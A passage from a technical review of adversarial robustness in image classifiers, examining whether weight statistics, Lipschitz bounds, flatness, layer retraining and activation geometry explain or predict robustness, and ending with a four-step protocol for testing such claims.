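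Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features at a time, to study ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, clean images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features and PGD examples activated 351, which fits the idea that attacks combine many small effects. But FGSM examples activated only 128. Either less overlap between features or smaller dense mixtures could explain these results. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could measure superposition in ResNet-18 only indirectly and could not change it directly.

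In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled how much categories overlapped inside a network by changing the number of dimensions. In an artificial task, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had a separate dimension for each category. With fewer dimensions, the categories overlapped and attacks succeeded. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, they narrowed the layer before the output and used the output weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

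Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on superposition to future work. The sparse-coding theory describes a case without superposition, where all features are at right angles and the network has more neurons than features. Standard training still mixes the features in this case. A wider layer could therefore reduce the vulnerability caused by overlapping features without preventing dense mixtures.

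## Whether weight differences explain or predict robustness

A network's weights determine its robust accuracy, but networks with very different weights can behave identically. A difference between two sets of weights may therefore have no effect on robustness.

### Different weights, same network

Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights of 0.3 and −0.4, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For inputs of 1 and 0.5, it computes 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 and sends 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes the first result to 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, but the neuron still sends 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

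This works for every input, because ReLU(10z) is always 10 × ReLU(z). Apart from rounding, the network's outputs, its gradients with respect to the image, and its robust accuracy stay the same. But the length of the neuron's incoming weight vector has grown from 0.5 to 5. The same rescaling works for a whole layer, as *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

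A useful measure of the weights should not change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Most common measures pass only part of this test.

| Measure | Whole layer rescaled | One neuron rescaled | Neurons reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (ℓ2 norm) of a layer's weights | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Cosine between a neuron's old and new incoming weights | Same | Same for that neuron, but changes for those it feeds | Changes |
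| Share of filters that are tiny relative to the layer's largest weight | Same | Can change | Same |
| Number of weights that are exactly zero | Same | Same | Same |

The cosine compares neurons by position, so reordering them changes it. Enlarging one filter can change relative sparsity because it may raise the layer's largest weight and push other filters below the threshold.

Weight decay limits this freedom in practice. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which the rescaling above raised from 4.25 to 25.04, so training with weight decay would tend to undo the rescaling. This is another reason to compare networks trained with the same weight decay, though their scales may still differ.

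### A guarantee from the weights alone

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the ℓ2 length of any input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore limits how much a change δ to the image can alter the scores:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\Big(\prod_{k}\lVert W_k\rVert_2\Big)\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

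A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify any change to its input, and the product of its layers' norms is an upper bound on that constant. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated these norms for AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product is about 793,000, leaving out the network's normalisation layers.

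Suppose the correct category's score is 10 higher than every other score. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the bound times the length of δ, so no change shorter than 10/(1.41 × 793,000), or about 0.000009, can alter the label. Even changing one colour value by one brightness level gives δ a length of 0.0039, about 440 times that limit. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065 per colour value, or an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 over a whole image. We can't tell from the bound whether any change with a length between 0.000009 and 2.5 would have altered the label.

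Some of the slack in the bound can be seen in a tiny network with one input x, two ReLU neurons with weights of 1 and −1, and an output that adds them. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound, which is the product of the norms, is 2. But only one of the neurons can be active at a time, so the output is |x|, which never changes faster than x does. If the neurons took absolute values instead of using ReLUs, the output would be 2|x| and the bound would be exact. The product is valid for any activation function that does not magnify changes, so it does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to this generality. In a deep network, the excess can multiply from layer to layer.

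The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. If two neurons each pass one input straight through, both layers have a norm of 1 and the product is 1. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it raises the first layer's norm to 10 and leaves the second's at 1, so the bound grows tenfold. Multiplying all the output weights by 10 also raises the bound tenfold, but every lead between scores grows by the same factor, so the labels are as hard to change as before. Ranking networks by this bound without considering the leads is therefore a mistake.

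Tighter bounds exist, but *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that calculating the exact constant is NP-hard. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), programs that find exact values around a given image work only for small networks. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small enough value of the bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large value does not show that any exist. Some certified accuracies are based on small values of the bound.

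### Flatness and the gap between training and test images

Researchers can also change the weights slightly and measure how much the loss on adversarial examples rises. If it barely rises, they call the loss landscape flat. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* scales each random change to the size of the filter it alters, so that rescaling the weights does not distort the result.

A ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs ended with 84% accuracy under PGD on the training images but only 43% on the test images. The gap widened during training as the loss landscape around the model's weights became sharper. Across several training methods, those that produced flatter landscapes tended to have smaller gaps. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a similar correlation, using flatness measures designed to be unaffected by the scale of the weights.

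However, flatness did not predict which network was most robust. Stopping training early, at around epoch 100, produced the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. It did not produce the highest test accuracy, because accuracy under attack on the training images had reached only 60%. Measuring flatness also requires running attacks, so it cannot replace them.

### Retraining some of the layers

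All these comparisons are correlational. Adversarial training changes many things about the weights at once, and the failure of Mądry and colleagues' hand-built networks shows that copying a visible difference into a network does not necessarily make it robust. A stronger test is to change some of the weights and attack the network again.

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, studied two ResNet and two VGG architectures. They divided each network into six modules and gave the whole network either standard or adversarial training. They then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them with the other method, keeping the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, they used seven-step PGD at 8/255 for adversarial training and 200 steps for testing.

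| Starting network | Retrained modules | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The first three, adversarially | Robustness close to its highest level |
| Standard | Only late ones, adversarially | Little robustness |
| Adversarially trained | The first two, with standard training | Robustness lost, clean accuracy barely changed |
| Adversarially trained | Only late ones, with standard training | Robustness largely kept |

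When they moved the dividing line one layer at a time in ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed most. They also tried every combination of modules, and none was robust without adversarially trained early layers. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reported that retraining only the final layers of robust CIFAR networks on clean images did not reduce their accuracy under PGD, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

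These results do not match where the weights differ most. Gavrikov and Keuper found the largest filter differences in the late layers of CIFAR networks, yet adversarially retraining late layers did little to improve robustness. The size of a weight difference is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to robustness. The first layer is the exception, as it stands out in both kinds of study.

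### What retraining leaves open

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that the vulnerability is associated with the early layers. Their experiment isolates the effect of the retrained module's position, because the frozen layers are identical before and after, but the order of the layers could also explain the result. A retrained early module can remove an attacker's change before it reaches the later layers, whereas a retrained late module receives signals that the frozen early layers have already distorted. The success of retraining the early layers therefore doesn't establish that the vulnerability originates there.

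The number of retrained weights also varies with the module's position. Siddiqui and Breuel tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that the first modules alone were not enough and the middle ones mattered too. They suggest this is partly because the later modules hold most of the weights. Retraining also replaces all of a module's weights at once, so it cannot show whether sparsity, filter shape or some other property made the difference.

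Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, got a conflicting result from a similar experiment. They divided a standard ResNet-18 into four blocks and retrained selected blocks adversarially. Retraining only the first block hurt accuracy on both clean and altered images, and retraining later blocks did less harm. One block may be too little to retrain, since Siddiqui and Breuel's gains continued up to the third module. Siddiqui and Breuel also mixed clean images into the retraining on CIFAR-10, which helps preserve clean accuracy. Nobody has run both versions with the same settings, so the importance of the early layers is less certain than either study alone suggests.

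Siddiqui and Breuel also used a simpler test from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), which resets one layer to its initial weights without any retraining. Resetting an early layer of a standard network tended to raise its accuracy under attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because severe damage to a network can also raise that accuracy. An intact standard network scores about 0% under attack on CIFAR-10, while one so damaged that it gives every image the same label would score 10% with or without an attack.

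### Training with a weight statistic as the target

A more specific intervention adds a penalty on one property of the weights to the training loss. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the correlation between weights. In the theory behind it, random noise is added to the trained weights to derive a limit on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. Earlier versions treated the noise in each weight as independent. Jin and colleagues allowed it to be correlated, and derived a limit on the error under attack that becomes tighter as the correlations shrink.

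Calculating these correlations at every training step would be too slow. S2O instead uses a penalty, scaled by a strength α, that is based on the activations entering the last layer for both clean and altered images. Jin and colleagues checked a sample of weights afterwards and found lower correlations. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where α = 0 is ordinary adversarial training.

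| α | Clean | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 46.7% |

A small penalty helped under both attacks, but at α = 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 1.5 points higher than with ordinary training, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.6 points lower. Adding S2O to a larger network trained with TRADES and weight perturbation also raised PGD accuracy, from 59.67% to 61.12%, and lowered AutoAttack accuracy, from 56.2% to 55.9%. Part of the improvement under PGD may therefore come from making PGD less effective. In most of the other comparisons, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

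This design is better than comparing published networks, because the architecture, the images and the rest of the training stay the same. But it does not isolate the effect of weight correlation. The penalty acts directly on activations, and lower weight correlations could be a side effect of whatever improves robustness. As the penalty grew, training accuracy also fell and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, as happens with many methods that reduce overfitting. A control penalty that narrowed the gap equally without lowering the correlations would help separate the effect of lower correlations from that of reduced overfitting. Several training runs per setting would also help, since the differences under AutoAttack are small and Jin and colleagues list a single figure for each setting.

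### Looking at activations instead

Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, because they show how a network responds to particular images. Siddiqui and Breuel compared the activations of a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images. With standard training, the two sets of activations hardly overlapped after the fourth block, but with adversarial training they matched closely.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks one layer at a time to keep the activations for images of the same category close together relative to those for different categories. The resulting networks resisted FGSM and random noise better than an ordinarily trained network. However, FGSM and random noise are weak tests, and these networks use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs and can make gradients tiny. Testing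 the networks with PGD and a gradient-free attack would show how much of the improvement is real.

Activation measures are also unreliable when the attack is weak. If masked gradients keep PGD from moving away from the original image, the activations will not change either, and the network will look both accurate and stable.

### A ranking that depended on the attack

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) argue that activations can provide information that accuracy under attack does not. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, three with standard training and 45 with adversarial training. Each adversarially trained network used one of three single-step attacks (FGSM, an ℓ2 attack and an attack they call ℓ∞) at one of five budgets, with three random seeds per combination.

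To measure how far an attack moves a network's internal representation of an image, they reduced the 64 outputs of the last hidden layer to three dimensions. They then divided the average distance between each clean image and its altered version by the median distance between clean images. Dividing by the median keeps the measure the same when the whole layer is rescaled. Reordering the neurons should not change it either.

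Ismalej and colleagues first tested each network against the attack it had trained on. The ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy and so appeared the most robust. But when averaged over all three attacks, their activations moved the furthest of any adversarially trained group at the three largest budgets. The activations of the FGSM-trained networks moved the least. Ismalej and colleagues describe the two rankings as opposite, although the only change in order was that the ℓ∞-trained networks fell from first to last. The FGSM-trained networks ranked above the ℓ2-trained ones both times.

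The conflict comes from the attacks. FGSM changes every pixel by ε. The attack called ℓ∞ divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full amount. For three pixels with gradients of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the changes are:

| Attack | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
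| "ℓ∞" | +0.1 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

Both attacks obey the same ℓ∞ limit, but the second uses little of it. At 8/255, it changed the MNIST images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for FGSM. The networks with standard training lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under this attack and 23.2 under FGSM, so it was a much easier test for the ℓ∞-trained networks.

Ismalej and colleagues also ran every attack on every network, so the networks can be compared fairly. The next table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost at 8/255.

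| Training | Under the network's own attack | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 23.2 |
| FGSM | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| ℓ2 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| "ℓ∞" | 4.4 | 15.3 |

Under FGSM, the three adversarially trained groups rank in the same order as in the activation ranking. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that using equal values of ε did not make the tests equal, and suggest matching attacks by the size of the changes they make. The experiment is therefore better evidence against comparing networks on different attacks than against using accuracy.

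Accuracy and the movement of the activations measure different things. Under FGSM at 32/255, ℓ∞ training reduced the loss of accuracy by 16%, from 85.6 points to 72.1, and the movement of the activations by 28%. The label changes only when the activations cross the boundary between two categories, which can take a large movement or a small one.

### Testing a claim about weights

Suppose a researcher believes that networks with fewer near-zero filters are more robust. Four steps would make the claim much harder to satisfy by accident:

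1. **State the measure in advance.** The researcher writes down the threshold for "near zero", the layers to include and the expected direction of the effect. They also rescale and reorder a few networks and check that the measure stays the same. If it changes, it needs a normalised version.
2. **Predict the robustness of held-out models.** These should include architectures and training methods that played no part in choosing the measure. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested existing measures in this spirit, checking whether their relationship with robustness on new images holds across diverse settings. Most of the held-out networks should be adversarially trained, since a measure that only separates them from standard networks may be detecting the training method. It should also predict better than clean accuracy or network size does.
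3. **Intervene on the measure.** The researcher trains networks with a penalty on near-zero filters, at several strengths and with several seeds, keeping everything else the same. A control group gets a penalty of similar strength on something unrelated. If the claim is right, robustness should rise as near-zero filters become rarer, and by more than in the control group.
4. **Attack every changed network again.** Adversarial examples built for the old weights may fail on the new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation* found that earlier studies had severely underestimated the loss by reusing a fixed set of examples after changing the weights. The new attacks should include AutoAttack and, if the intervention could affect the gradients, an adaptive attack.
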